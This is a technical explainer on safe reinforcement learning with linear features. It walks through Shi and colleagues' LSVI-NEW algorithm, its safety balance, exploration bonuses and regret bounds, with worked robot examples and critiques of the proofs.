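When the balance is zero, the seed policy is still safe, but the learner is no longer guaranteed to improve at a known rate.

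If the cost does not depend on the next state and no state is unsafe, the spread disappears and there is no need to look ahead. The safety balance then reduces to the margin of Amani and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues note that their exploration bonus depends on this margin in the same way.

### One erratic action lowers the balance everywhere

The spread is a maximum over all states, actions and steps. Suppose 999 of the robot's 1,000 possible moves have outcomes whose costs differ by at most 0.05, while a jump in one far corner of the platform can end in states whose costs differ by 0.3. That one jump makes the balance in the example above zero, even if the best route goes nowhere near it. If the designer forbids the jump, the spread drops to 0.05 and the balance rises to 0.25, but this can lower the best achievable reward if the jump is part of the best route.

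The proof by Shi and colleagues shows why the maximum is taken over the whole problem. It starts from the best safe action in a given state. Because that action is safe, even its worst next state has a cost within the limit, so a next state whose cost is 0.1 lower than the worst one's is at least 0.1 below the limit. At this point, the proof uses only the spread of the best action. But the learner can't compute that spread because it doesn't know which action is best, so the proof replaces it with the largest spread in the whole problem.

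### What more data can and cannot change

The learner is uncertain about an action's cost for two reasons. It has only estimates of the weights $\gamma_h$, and even with perfect estimates it would not know which state comes next. Data reduce the first kind of uncertainty. Shi and colleagues compare the true difference in cost between an action's possible next states with the learner's estimate of it. The estimate can exceed the true difference by at most twice the confidence width, the allowance that the learner adds to each estimated cost. This width shrinks towards zero as episodes accumulate. If the true difference is 0.04 and twice the width is 0.1, the estimate may be as high as 0.14. With about a hundred times as much relevant data, it would be at most about 0.05.

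The next-state spread $\Delta_\phi(c)$ stays the same throughout learning because it depends only on the features, the possible next states and $L$, all of which the learner knows before it starts. Part of the spread comes from chance, and the rest comes from not knowing the weights. In the case with closeness and tilt, a learner with good estimates could discover that two outcomes have the same cost, but the algorithm would still allow for a difference of 0.1.

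The proof also shows how the fixed and the shrinking quantities interact. Consider one step alone, and let $b$ be its current balance and $\ell$ twice the largest confidence width among the best action's possible next states. The guaranteed share of the way from the seed transition to the best action is

$$\frac{b-\ell}{b+\ell}.$$

With a balance of 0.2, this is 33% when $\ell$ is 0.1 and 90% when $\ell$ is 0.01. With a balance of 0.05, it is negative when $\ell$ is 0.1, which guarantees nothing, and 67% when $\ell$ is 0.01. With a balance of zero, it is $-1$ for every positive $\ell$, so more data never produce a guarantee.

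A designer has more influence on the balance than the data do. Better tyres could reduce the range of places the robot might end up, a more cautious seed policy would lower the known cost, and a tighter value of $L$ would reduce the spread without any change to the robot.

### How loose the bound can be

The definition has a side effect that Shi and colleagues do not discuss. They use the same features for costs and probabilities, and the same $L$ for both weight vectors. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument therefore applies to probabilities too:

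$$|P_h(s' \mid s,a) - P_h(s'' \mid s,a)| \le L\,\|\phi(s,a,s') - \phi(s,a,s'')\|_2 \le \Delta_\phi(c).$$

The spread can't be smaller than the difference in probability between any two possible next states of the same action. On the platform, a step along the ledge ends in the intended cell with probability 0.95 and in a fall with probability 0.05, so the spread is at least 0.9. With a limit of 0.5, the balance is negative whatever the seed policy's cost, even if both outcomes have the same cost. Taken literally, the spread of 0.1 in the worked example means that the possible next states of each action have almost equal probabilities.

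This looks fixable. The only property of the spread that the proof uses is that it is at least as large as the true differences in cost. A separate bound on the length of $\gamma_h$, with distances measured only in the features that affect cost, would also have this property. A common outcome and a rare one could then have a small spread.

Even a separate bound can be far too large if the features are poorly chosen. The simplest way to fit a finite problem into the model is to give every transition its own feature, equal to 1 for that transition and 0 for all others. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Feature Mapping* (2020) lists this as a special case, with one feature for each combination of state, action and next state. With 20 cells and 4 actions, that makes 1,600 features. Any two transitions are then $\sqrt2$ apart, and the weight vector is the list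 of all costs. If a dozen transitions cost 0.5 each and the rest cost nothing, the vector's length is $\sqrt3$ and the spread is about 2.4, although no two costs differ by more than 0.5. Scaling the features down does not help, because the weights must grow by the same factor.

The balance is most useful when the possible outcomes of an action are close together and have similar features. If a robot always lands within 5 centimetres of its target, two outcomes of the same step are at most 10 centimetres apart. If the cost changes by at most 0.01 per centimetre, their costs differ by at most 0.1. The designer has to know this maximum rate beforehand, just as the Mars rover example required knowing how quickly the safety of the terrain could change with distance.

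### The safety test does not use the balance

This looseness doesn't make the robot less safe, because the algorithm's conditions for permitting an action don't contain $\Delta_\phi(c)$ or $\Delta_c$. The algorithm, from Shi and colleagues, permits an action only if every possible next state respects the limit and leaves a safe way to continue. Since the true costs are unknown, it uses estimates and adds a confidence width to each.

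Suppose the limit is 0.6 and an action has two possible next states, with estimated costs of 0.42 and 0.50 and confidence widths of 0.05 and 0.08. The pessimistic costs are 0.47 and 0.58, so the action passes the first condition whether the balance is 0.2 or 0.05. If the second width were 0.12, the second pessimistic cost would be 0.62 and the action would fail regardless of the balance.

To test a transition, the algorithm splits its features into a component along the seed transition's features and a component perpendicular to them. The seed cost determines the cost of the first component exactly, so only the second needs an estimate and a confidence width. A transition that resembles the seed transition is therefore easier to certify as safe.

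The balance instead determines how strongly the algorithm favours actions whose safety is still uncertain, which it does by adding bonuses to their estimated value. When the balance is small, the safety test leaves the learner fewer ways to gather information, so the learner needs larger bonuses to compensate. An action that fails the test remains off limits however large its bonus is.

Safety and learning speed share one input, $L$, because the confidence widths also depend on it. If the designer sets $L$ below the true length of the weight vectors, the balance looks larger than it is and the widths are too narrow, so the robot may accept an action that breaks the limit. Setting $L$ too high makes the robot more cautious and weakens the guarantee on how fast it learns.

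## How does an algorithm use the safety balance to explore?

Shi and colleagues call their algorithm LSVI-NEW, for "Least-Square Value Iteration by lookiNg ahEad and peeking backWard". It begins with a warm-up, during which the robot follows only the seed policy. It then makes a new plan before every episode, working backwards from the last step to the first. At each step it re-estimates the costs, finds the actions it can certify as safe, and estimates how much reward each of them leads to. The robot then runs the episode, always taking the certified action with the highest estimated value. The algorithm uses the safety balance only in computing these value estimates.

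The learner knows the rewards in advance but has to learn the costs and the transition probabilities. After each step, it observes its new state and a noisy measurement of the cost.

### The warm-up

For the first $K'$ episodes, the robot follows only the seed policy, which is safe, and records the costs. Shi and colleagues borrow this idea from work on bandits, which are decision problems with a single step.

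The learner already knows the cost of one seed transition at each step, so the warm-up helps only if it reveals the costs of other transitions. If the floor were never slippery and the robot repeated one fixed route, every warm-up episode would produce the same transitions, and the robot would learn nothing about others. On a slippery floor, the same policy leads to different cells in different episodes, and the costs of those transitions help the learner estimate the unknown weights. The regret theorem includes a positive constant, $\lambda_0$, for how quickly the warm-up gathers information in the least explored direction. A designer therefore needs a seed policy that is safe and has some variety.

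### Estimating the cost of a transition

As before, the algorithm separates a multiple of the seed transition's features, $\phi^0$, from a perpendicular remainder:

$$\phi = \rho\,\phi^0 + \phi^{\perp}.$$

The cost of the first component is exactly $\rho c_h^0$. For the remainder, the algorithm subtracts the known component from every past cost measurement and finds the weights $\hat\gamma_h$ that best fit what is left. This is least-squares regression with a small pull towards zero, whose strength is $\lambda$. The pessimistic cost is then

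$$\tilde c_h = \rho\,c_h^0 + \langle \hat\gamma_h, \phi^{\perp}\rangle + \beta u_h, \qquad u_h = \sqrt{(\phi^{\perp})^{\top}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi^{\perp}}.$$

The matrix $\Lambda_h$ records how much data the learner has in each direction, so $u_h$ is large for transitions unlike any the learner has seen. Multiplying this uncertainty by the constant $\beta$ gives the confidence width $\beta u_h$.

Suppose, again ignoring transition probabilities, that each transition has two features. The first is always 1 and the second is the robot's tilt. The seed transition has no tilt and a cost of 0.2, and each unit of tilt adds 0.4 to the true cost. With $\lambda = 2$, $\beta = 2$ and no data, the pessimistic cost is 0.34 for a transition with a tilt of 0.1 and 0.91 for one with a tilt of 0.5. If the limit is 0.6, the robot may tilt by 0.1 but not by 0.5.

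After 2,300 steps with a tilt of 0.1, the estimate for a tilt of 0.5 is about 0.38, with a confidence width of 0.2. If the noise has averaged out, the pessimistic cost of the larger tilt is therefore 0.58, and the robot may now tilt by 0.5 although it has never tilted that far. In practice it would reach that tilt sooner, because tilts of 0.2 and 0.3 would pass the test earlier and are more informative than a tilt of 0.1.

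### Certifying actions from the last step backwards

With these costs, the algorithm applies the two conditions for a safe action, using estimates in place of the true values:

$$\max_{s' \in \mathcal{S}_h(s,a)} \tilde c_h(s,a,s') \le \bar c \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathcal{S}_h(s,a) \subseteq \hat{\mathcal{S}}^{\text{safe}}_{h+1}.$$

The algorithm certifies any action that meets both conditions and any state with at least one such action. The set $\hat{\mathcal{S}}^{\text{safe}}_{h+1}$ contains the states it has already certified for the next step. Amani and colleagues use the same kind of cost estimate but need only the first condition, because no state in their setting is unsafe.

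Suppose an episode has two steps and the limit is 0.6. At the first step, action $a$ leads to state $x$ with probability 0.99 and to state $y$ with probability 0.01. The worst pessimistic cost of action $a$ on its own is 0.4. Another action, $b$, always leads to $x$.

The algorithm starts with the second step. It certifies $x$ because some action there has a worst pessimistic cost of 0.3. It does not certify $y$, because the only action there has a worst pessimistic cost of 0.7. It then moves back to the first step, where $a$ meets the first condition but not the second, since $y$ is a possible next state. It therefore bars $a$ and leaves the robot with $b$.

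The 1% probability does not affect this result. A limit on the average would reverse it, because the average pessimistic cost at the second step is only $0.99 \times 0.3 + 0.01 \times 0.7 = 0.304$.

The pessimistic cost of 0.7 at $y$ might consist of an estimate of 0.5 and a confidence width of 0.2. If more data reduce the width to 0.05, the pessimistic cost falls to 0.55, and the algorithm certifies $y$ and then $a$. This takes roughly sixteen times as much relevant data. Because the robot may not take $a$, the data have to come from other transitions with similar features, which is why the linear model is essential. If the true cost at $y$ were 0.65, more data would confirm that $a$ is unsafe.

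If $y$ had a second action with a worst pessimistic cost of 0.5, the algorithm could have certified $y$ from the start. In longer episodes, a missing certificate can rule out actions many steps earlier. If $a$ were the only action in its state, that state would have no certificate either, and the algorithm would bar every earlier action that might lead there. A single better estimate can likewise allow the algorithm to enter a whole region of states.

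### Why no step breaks the limit

To prove their safety guarantee, Shi and colleagues first show that the pessimistic costs really are pessimistic. With probability at least $1-p$, the distance between the estimated and true weights, measured with the matrix $\Lambda_h$, never exceeds

$$\beta_1 = \sigma\sqrt{d\,\log\!\Big(\frac{2 + 2HKD^2/\lambda}{p}\Big)} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,L,$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale of the measurement noise and $D$ is a bound on the length of the features. The first term allows for noise and the second for the pull towards zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the estimated cost of any transition is then wrong by at most $\beta_1 u_h$. Since the algorithm uses a $\beta$ at least as large as $\beta_1$, no transition costs more than its pessimistic cost, including transitions the robot has never made.

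The rest is an induction backwards through the episode. At the last step, the pessimistic cost of every certified state is within the limit, so its true cost is too. Suppose the robot can continue safely from every state certified for step $h+1$. If it takes a certified action at step $h$, the first condition keeps the cost within the limit wherever it lands, and the second ensures that it lands in a certified state, from which it can continue safely. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the start.

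Strengthening the guarantee a lot widens the margins only slightly. With five features, a million ten-step episodes, $D = 1$ and $\lambda = 5$, reducing $p$ from 5% to 0.05% increases the noise term in $\beta_1$ by about 12%.

The algorithm's margins may be much wider than the safety proof requires, however. LSVI-NEW uses a single $\beta$ for costs and for values, and sets it to the larger of $\beta_1$ and

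$$b_\beta\, dH\sqrt{\log(dHK/p)},$$

where $b_\beta$ is a constant that Shi and colleagues do not specify. In the example with $p = 5\%$, and with $\sigma = L = b_\beta = 1$, the second quantity is about 228 and $\beta_1$ is about 12. The proof would still hold if the safety test used $\beta_1$ alone, and the robot could then certify new actions with far less data.

The induction doesn't use the transition probabilities or the value estimates, so a badly chosen exploration bonus can't make the robot break the limit.

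### Estimating values and choosing an action

To value an action, the algorithm adds its known reward to the expected value of the next state. Suppose a step along the platform either succeeds, after which the robot can expect a further reward of 6, or ends in a harmless slip, after which it can expect 4. If the engineer's dry-floor and wet-floor models again give chances of 1% and 21%, this time for a slip, they predict averages of 5.98 and 5.58. On the 80–20 blend, the true average is

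$$0.8 \times 5.98 + 0.2 \times 5.58 = 5.9.$$

The learner is not given the weights 0.8 and 0.2, so it estimates them with a second least-squares regression, which compares such predictions with the estimated values of the states where the robot landed.

It then adds the usual exploration bonus for uncertainty about these weights and three new bonuses for uncertainty about safety. It caps the total at $H$ because no episode can earn more than 1 per step. The robot takes the certified action with the highest total.

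### Caution gets in the way of optimism

Optimism about reward ordinarily works because the robot corrects an overestimate by acting on it. If an action is worse than it looks, the robot learns this by trying it, and if the action is as good as it looks, the robot loses nothing. For this to work, the estimated value of the robot's plan must be at least the true value of the best policy. Otherwise the robot might settle for a mediocre plan and never discover a better one.

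The safety test can break this requirement. Suppose the seed route earns 5 and the best action would earn 9, but the algorithm can't yet certify the best action. It can certify an action a third of the way from the seed to the best one, but that action earns only 3. A robot that chose by reward alone would keep to the seed route and never gather the data that could certify the best action.

Shi and colleagues resolve this by making the intermediate action look better than it is. Take the earlier result for one step alone. With current balance $b$ and $\ell = 2\beta u$, where $u$ is the uncertainty of the best action, the certified action gets at least a share $(b-\ell)/(b+\ell)$ of the way from the seed to the best action. Its reward and its uncertainty are then at least roughly the same share of the best action's. If $Q^*$ is the value of the best action and $\epsilon$ is the weight of the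 bonus, the certified action looks good enough when

$$\frac{b-\ell}{b+\ell}\,\big(Q^* + \epsilon u\big) \ge Q^*, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \epsilon \ge \frac{4\beta Q^*}{b-\ell}.$$

Since $Q^*$ is at most $H$, a weight of $4\beta H/(b-\ell)$ is always enough. The balance appears in the denominator because a robot with a smaller balance can certify only actions further from the best one, and these need a larger weight to appear worth taking.

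In the example, $b = 0.2$ and $\ell = 0.1$ give a share of one third. The smallest sufficient weight adds a bonus of 6 to the intermediate action's value of 3. This makes the action look as good as the best one, and the robot tries it. As data accumulate and $\ell$ falls to 0.01, the bonus needed drops to about 0.86.

The argument depends on similar actions having similar consequences, as well as on intermediate actions. Shi and colleagues require that transitions with similar features earn similar rewards and lead to similar transitions later. Otherwise, an action very close to the best one might earn almost nothing, or take the robot to a different part of the platform.

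Wei and colleagues avoid the conflict by allowing some violations. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they bound the total violation by $H\sqrt{dK}$, which is about 22,000 for a million ten-step episodes with five features.

### Bonuses for uncertain transitions, futures and pasts

A robot that plans several steps ahead can miss the best policy because of what happens at other steps in the episode, so LSVI-NEW uses three safety bonuses. Each multiplies a weight by the largest uncertainty $u$ within a group of transitions. Here $b_h$ is the current balance at step $h$, $f_h$ is the future balance, and $\kappa$ is an allowance for the uncertainty that remains after the warm-up. The constant $\tilde\delta$, between 0 and 1, comes from the assumption about similar actions.

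| Bonus | Transitions it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Transition | All possible next states of the action under consideration | $\dfrac{4\beta H}{\tilde\delta}\cdot\dfrac{f_h/b_h}{f_h-(f_h/b_h)\kappa}$ |
| Future | Everything that could follow from the present state | $\dfrac{4\beta H}{\tilde\delta}\cdot\dfrac{1}{f_h-\kappa}$ |
| Past | All possible next states of the episode's first action | $\dfrac{4\beta H}{b_1}$ |

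The transition bonus makes the robot favor actions whose own costs are uncertain. Suppose an episode has ten steps, with $\tilde\delta = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.02$. A familiar action has an estimated value of 7, and an unfamiliar one has an estimated value of 6 and a confidence width of 0.01. If the current and future balances are both 0.2, the unfamiliar action's transition bonus is $4 \times 10 \times 0.01/0.18 \approx 2.2$. This raises its total to about 8.2, so the robot tries it. If both balances were 0.5, the bonus would be only 0.8 and the robot would choose the familiar action.

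The cap on values limits the effect of a large bonus. In the same example, the transition bonus alone reaches the cap of 10 at a confidence width of 0.045 or more. With a balance of 0.05, a width of 0.0075 is enough. Until the widths fall below 0.0075, all uncertain actions have the same estimated value, so the robot has no reason to prefer one to another.

The future bonus addresses the case in the two-step example, where the algorithm barred $a$ because of what might happen at $y$, so even perfect knowledge of the cost of $a$ would not have helped. The bonus raises the value of states from which the robot could still meet uncertain transitions, which makes earlier actions that lead to those states more attractive. It depends only on the state, so it does not affect the choice between two actions in the same state.

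The past bonus is needed because the robot and the best policy may visit entirely different states. If the best route runs along the north side of the platform and the robot has turned south, the two can't be compared state by state. Shi and colleagues instead prove that the estimated value of a state the robot has found is at least the true value of the state it missed on the best policy's route. To ensure this, they reward uncertainty about the first action, which affects everything that follows.

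As written, the past bonus uses the first action of the current episode, which the robot has not yet chosen when it plans. The bonus is also the same for every state and action, so it would never change which action the robot chooses. For the bonus to influence the first step, an implementation has to compute it separately for each possible first action.

### The ratio that cancels

Shi and colleagues say they put the ratio of future to current balance into the transition weight so that the weight increases with it. If the current balance is small but the future balance is large, they argue, the robot should still be encouraged to explore. But multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $b_h/f_h$ gives

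$$\frac{4\beta H}{\tilde\delta}\cdot\frac{f_h/b_h}{f_h-(f_h/b_h)\kappa} = \frac{4\beta H}{\tilde\delta}\cdot\frac{1}{b_h-\kappa}.$$

The ratio and the future balance both cancel. The formula and explanation are the same in the preprint and the version Shi and colleagues published at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning.

The earlier three-step example, with seed costs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, shows the effect. The weights below use $\kappa = 0.02$ and are in units of $4\beta H/\tilde\delta$.

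| Step | Current balance | Future balance | Ratio | Transition weight | Future weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Step 1 has a lower ratio than step 3 but a higher transition weight. The claim is true only if the future balance stays fixed while the current one shrinks, because the ratio and the weight then both rise. If the current balance stays fixed, a larger future balance changes nothing.

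The future balance is never larger than the current balance, because it also accounts for the current step's seed cost. The situation that motivated the ratio therefore can't occur.

The ratio comes from the proof. When the robot has to allow for uncertainty now ($\ell_1$) and later ($\ell_2$), the guaranteed share of the way to the best action is a product of two fractions, and the combined bonus has to make up for

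$$(b+\ell_1)(f+\ell_2) - (b-\ell_1)(f-\ell_2) = 2\,(f\ell_1 + b\ell_2).$$

Dividing by $b$ leaves the ratio $f/b$ in front of $\ell_1$ and a denominator of about $f-(f/b)\ell_1-\ell_2$, which is the same for the transition and future weights. Shi and colleagues simplify this denominator differently in the two weights, and the simplified transition denominator makes the ratio cancel exactly. If both weights used $f-\kappa$, the ratio would remain, but the claim would still fail because, for a current balance of 0.2, the transition weight would fall from 6.3 to 5.6 as the future balance rose from 0.1 to 0.2.

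The practical consequences are small. The simplified formula is close to the one Shi and colleagues give for problems with only unsafe actions, where the weight is $4\beta H/(\bar c-c_h^0)$. The future balance still affects exploration through the future bonus, but the robot explores more when that balance is smaller, which is the opposite of what they describe.

### Why a small balance needs a longer warm-up

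The allowance $\kappa$ has to be smaller than the balance. As $\kappa$ approaches the balance from below, the transition and future weights grow without limit. If $\kappa$ were larger than the balance, these weights would be negative, and the robot would avoid the transitions it needs to learn about.

The seed action shows why the uncertainty has to be this small. Suppose the limit is 0.6, the known seed cost is 0.3 and the next-state spread is 0.1. The seed action's other possible next states could then cost up to 0.4, which leaves a current balance of 0.2. A pessimistic cost can exceed the true cost by up to twice the confidence width, so the action is sure to pass the first condition once twice the width is at most 0.2. If the spread is 0.25, the balance is 0.05 and twice the width has to be at most 0.05. While the width is larger than that, the algorithm might fail to certify even the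 seed action, although a designer could exempt the seed policy from the test.

Shi and colleagues set

$$\kappa = \frac{4\beta D}{\lambda+\lambda_0K'}.$$

With $\beta = 2$, $D = 1$, $\lambda = 5$ and $\lambda_0 = 0.1$, the warm-up must last more than 350 episodes to bring $\kappa$ below a balance of 0.2, and more than 1,550 for a balance of 0.05.

These numbers are probably too low, because the formula appears to lack a square root. A confidence width shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so the natural bound on the remaining uncertainty is $4\beta D/\sqrt{\lambda+\lambda_0K'}$. The two warm-ups would then need about 16,000 and 256,000 episodes. A balance four times smaller would need a warm-up about sixteen times as long, instead of about four times as long.

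The regret theorem does not adjust the warm-up to the balance. It sets

$$K' = 4\beta D\sqrt{HK}\,\log(d/p),$$

which depends on the length of the whole run. For a million ten-step episodes, five features and $p = 5\%$, this comes to about 117,000 episodes, or 12% of the run. By the paper's formula, $\kappa$ is then about 0.0007, far below either balance. With the square root it is about 0.074, which is small enough for a balance of 0.2 but not for one of 0.05.

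## How much does a small safety balance slow learning?

A small balance limits how far the robot can move away from its seed policy at any one time, so the robot takes longer to reach the best safe policy. Shi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret of LSVI-NEW over $K$ episodes is at most of order

$$\frac{dH^3\sqrt{dK}}{\Delta_c},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $H$ the number of steps per episode. "Of order" means that we leave out constants and logarithms. If the balance falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the factor $1/\Delta_c$ rises from 5 to 20 and the bound quadruples. The average loss per episode is proportional to $1/(\Delta_c\sqrt K)$, so the robot with the smaller balance needs 16 times as many episodes before the theorem guarantees the same average.

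### Where the upper bound comes from

The bonuses keep the robot's estimate of its plan's value at least as high as the true value of the best safe policy. Its loss in an episode is therefore at most the amount by which it overestimates its own reward. Apart from random fluctuations, that amount is at most the sum of the bonuses it collects during the episode.

The safety bonuses multiply uncertainties by weights of order $\beta H/\Delta_c$, which is $dH^2/\Delta_c$ because $\beta$ is of order $dH$. For each step of the episode, the uncertainties add up to only about $\sqrt{dK}$ over the whole run, because every transition the robot makes reduces its uncertainty about similar ones. Multiplying $H$ steps by $dH^2/\Delta_c$ and by $\sqrt{dK}$ gives the bound.

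Standard results cover the sum of uncertainties over the transitions that the robot actually makes. But the safety bonuses use the largest uncertainty among the transitions it might make, including some it may never make. The proof cites the standard results without explaining why these largest uncertainties shrink as fast as those of the transitions it actually makes.

The bound is also very loose for runs of ordinary length. With five features, a million ten-step episodes and a balance of 0.2, it is about 56 million, but a robot that can earn at most 1 per step cannot lose more than 10 million. Ignoring constants, the bound falls below the most the robot could lose only after about 31 million episodes, or 500 million for a balance of 0.05. The formula is therefore a better guide to how regret grows than to how much a particular robot will lose.

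### What the lower bound leaves open

An upper bound may be high only because the proof is loose. A lower bound gives the regret that no safe algorithm can avoid on the hardest problems. Shi and colleagues give this one, for runs in which $K$ is at least 32 times the bound itself:

$$\max\left\{\frac{dH\sqrt K}{16\sqrt2},\; \frac{H}{24\,\Delta_c^2}\right\}.$$

When the balance falls from 0.2 to 0.05, $1/\Delta_c^2$ rises from 25 to 400, and the second term in the example above rises from about 10 to 167. The first term is about 2,200, so the lower bound is the same for both balances. The second term would exceed the first only if the balance were below about 0.014. This threshold is even lower for longer runs, because the first term grows with $K$ and the second does not.

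The lower bound thus shows that a small balance slows learning, but not that the $\sqrt K$ term must have $\Delta_c$ in its denominator. The paper describes the two bounds as matching within a factor of order $H^2\sqrt d$, which omits the balance. In a long run, the gap between them is a factor of $H^2\sqrt d/\Delta_c$, or about 1,100 for a balance of 0.2 and 4,500 for 0.05.

The proof of the second term compares two versions of a task that differ in the cost of one action, which is $\Delta_c$ above the limit in the first version and $\Delta_c$ below it in the second. To tell the versions apart, a learner has to try the action about $1/(4\Delta_c^2)$ times, which is 6 times for a balance of 0.2 and 100 times for 0.05. The problem is that the proof counts these tries in the first version, where the action is unsafe and a safe learner may not take it at all. The argument suits a limit on expected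 cost, under which a learner can offset an occasional risky action with safe ones. Each action in the task also has only one possible next state, so the true next-state spread is zero and the proof can't show how the spread affects learning.

### Why the factor is probably unavoidable

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, list eight safe algorithms, including their own, whose regret bounds have a safety margin in the denominator of the $\sqrt K$ term. They call it an open question whether any algorithm can avoid this dependence. A small example suggests that none can, at least if it must not violate the constraint.

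Suppose each episode has a single step, in which the robot picks a speed $x$ between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of $x$. The cost of standing still is known to be $m$ below the limit. The cost rises linearly with speed at a rate the robot doesn't know, and its cost measurements have normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. In one version of the task, the cost at full speed equals the limit, and in the other it exceeds the limit by $1/\sqrt K$.

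Over a million episodes, that difference is 0.001, which is also the standard error of an average of a million measurements. The robot therefore can't reliably tell the versions apart. To be safe in the second version, it must never exceed a speed of $m/(m+0.001)$. If it is safe there with 95% probability, a standard calculation shows that it has at least a 45% chance of staying below that speed throughout the first version too, where full speed would have been safe. Its loss is then at least

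$$K\cdot\frac{1/\sqrt K}{m+1/\sqrt K}\approx\frac{\sqrt K}{m}.$$

This is about 5,000 for a margin of 0.2 and 19,600 for a margin of 0.05. The loss from a small margin therefore keeps growing with the length of the run, because all of the reward lies within a cost range of width $m$. When $m$ is small, staying a little below the limit gives up a lot of reward.

In this example the balance equals the margin, because there is only one possible next state. It is unclear whether the next-state spread also slows learning, or whether it is in the denominator only because the proof has to allow for it.

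### Star convexity: actions in between

In the faulty two-version example, a safe learner can't try the doubtful action, and trying other actions gives no information about that action's cost. If the doubtful action is safe, the learner never finds out. That action earns 1/2 on the first step, while the best alternative known to be safe earns 1/8, so the learner loses at least 375,000 in reward over a million episodes, and its regret grows in proportion to $K$.

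To rule out such cases, Shi and colleagues adopt an assumption from Amani and colleagues called star convexity. In the simpler setting where costs don't depend on the next state, it says that if $\phi(s,a)$ are the features of any action and $\phi(s,a^0)$ those of the known safe action, then every blend

$$\alpha\,\phi(s,a) + (1-\alpha)\,\phi(s,a^0), \qquad 0\le\alpha\le1,$$

must be the features of some available action. The name comes from the shape of a star, in which a straight line connects every point to the centre without leaving the star, although a line between two of its tips may leave it. For LSVI-NEW, the blend has to work for all of an action's possible next states at once.

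A robot that can choose any speed up to a maximum may satisfy this assumption, but one that can only step north, south, east or west generally does not. Xiong, Du and Huang point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* that the assumption fails for ordinary finite problems in which each state and action has its own feature. It fails because a blend of two such features does not correspond to any action.

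Choosing at random between two actions does not fill the gap, because a hard limit has to hold on every trip.

### Lipschitz rewards and transitions

The robot may get closer and closer to the best action without its reward improving. Suppose it is rewarded only for deliveries made at full speed, and full speed is exactly at the safety limit. A robot that has certified speeds up to 99% of full speed still gets no reward.

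Shi and colleagues exclude this case with a Lipschitz assumption, which limits how fast one quantity can change with another. For any two safe actions $a$ and $a'$ at the same step,

$$\frac{r(a)-r(a')}{r(a^*)} \;\le\; \delta\,\frac{\|\phi(a)-\phi(a')\|_2}{\|\phi(a^*)-\phi(a^0)\|_2}, \qquad 0\le\delta\le1,$$

where $a^*$ is the best safe action, $a^0$ is the seed action, and we have left the states out of the notation. With $\delta=1$, an action whose distance from the best one is a fifth of the seed action's distance must earn at least 80% of the best reward.

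A second condition applies the same idea to the transitions that follow. Without it, the robot might have learned the best action at one step but still end up far from the best route at the next, and incur a loss in every episode.

A smaller $\delta$ describes a smoother problem, which should be easier, but it makes two of the algorithm's exploration bonuses larger because they have $\delta$ in their denominators. A designer can avoid this by using $\delta=1$, since a problem that satisfies the assumption with $\delta=0.1$ also satisfies it with $\delta=1$.

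### Learning without star convexity

Roknilamouki and colleagues require intermediate actions in only two places, so their analysis covers cases like the car at the intersection. First, every action within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the known safe action, measured in features, must be available. Second, from any safe action whose cost is within $\iota$ of the limit, the robot must be able to move back towards the known action until the cost is $\iota$ below the limit. Between these two regions, the set of actions can have gaps.

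The small variations with which their algorithm, NCS-LSVI, begins are safe because $\varepsilon$ is small enough that none of them can use up the margin. Afterwards it chooses the certified action with the highest optimistic value, much as Amani and colleagues do. Its regret is at most of order

$$\Big(1+\frac1m\Big)\sqrt{\log(1/m)\,d^3H^4K},$$

plus the cost of the initial phase. If the known action's margin, $m$, falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the factor in front rises from 6 to 21, nearly the same increase as for LSVI-NEW. The algorithm never breaks the limit, with high probability.

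The logarithm of $1/m$ comes from correcting a mistake in the earlier proof by Amani and colleagues. Proving that this type of learner's value estimates are reliable requires a finite list of functions that comes close to every estimate it might produce. In an ordinary problem, a small change in the learner's parameters changes its estimates only slightly, but with a safety test, it may also remove an action and make an estimate jump. Suppose the available speeds are 0 to 1/3 and 2/3 to 1, and the value of a state is the highest speed that passes the test. If the highest speed the test allows falls from 0.67 to 0.66, the value drops from 0.67 to 1/3. Roknilamouki and colleagues prove that such jumps can require a list at least as long as the number of states. Star convexity prevents the jumps, and the initial phase of NCS-LSVI makes the estimated safe set stable enough to control them. LSVI-NEW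 avoids the problem because its regression uses value estimates made before each episode.

A smaller margin $m$ requires a longer initial phase. The required length is proportional to $1/(\varepsilon^2\iota^2)$, and because $\varepsilon$ must be smaller than $m/\sqrt d$ and $\iota$ smaller than $m$, it grows at least as fast as $1/m^4$ as $m$ shrinks. With five features, ten steps and noise of scale 1, the theorem requires more than 70 million episodes when the margin is 0.2, and 256 times as many when it is 0.05. Far fewer may be enough in practice. In a simulation of a car merging into traffic, 2,000 initial episodes were enough for regret to grow more slowly than the number of episodes, and the car never broke its lane-keeping limit. A separate module prevented collisions, so the car did not have to learn that part of the task.

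In NCS-LSVI, the cost depends only on the state and the action, and a safe action is known in every state. The algorithm therefore has no next-state spread to subtract and no unsafe states to avoid, so it does not replace LSVI-NEW on a slippery platform.

### Giving up the seed policy

LSVI-AE, the algorithm by Wei and colleagues, needs no margin because it accepts some violations. It uses optimistic estimates of both costs and rewards, but subtracts a penalty from the value of any action that looks unsafe even on the optimistic cost estimate. The penalty's weight is at least $k$ in episode $k$ and also grows with past violations, so the algorithm explores freely at first and avoids apparently unsafe actions much more strictly later.

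Its regret is at most of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, which is smaller than the bound for LSVI-NEW by a factor of $H/\Delta_c$. With ten steps per episode, that factor is 50 for a safety balance of 0.2 and 200 for a balance of 0.05. In exchange, total violation may reach about 22,000 in the million-episode example. The paper also constructs a problem on which any algorithm's expected violation is at least of order $\sqrt{HK}$, or about 3,200 over a million episodes.

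Wei and colleagues tested LSVI-AE on a simulated frozen lake, a ten-by-ten grid with hazards where each step goes in the intended direction 90% of the time. Over 1,000 episodes, it earned about as much reward as an algorithm that ignored safety, with a much lower safety cost. It still violated the safety constraint in early episodes, which could have damaged a real robot.

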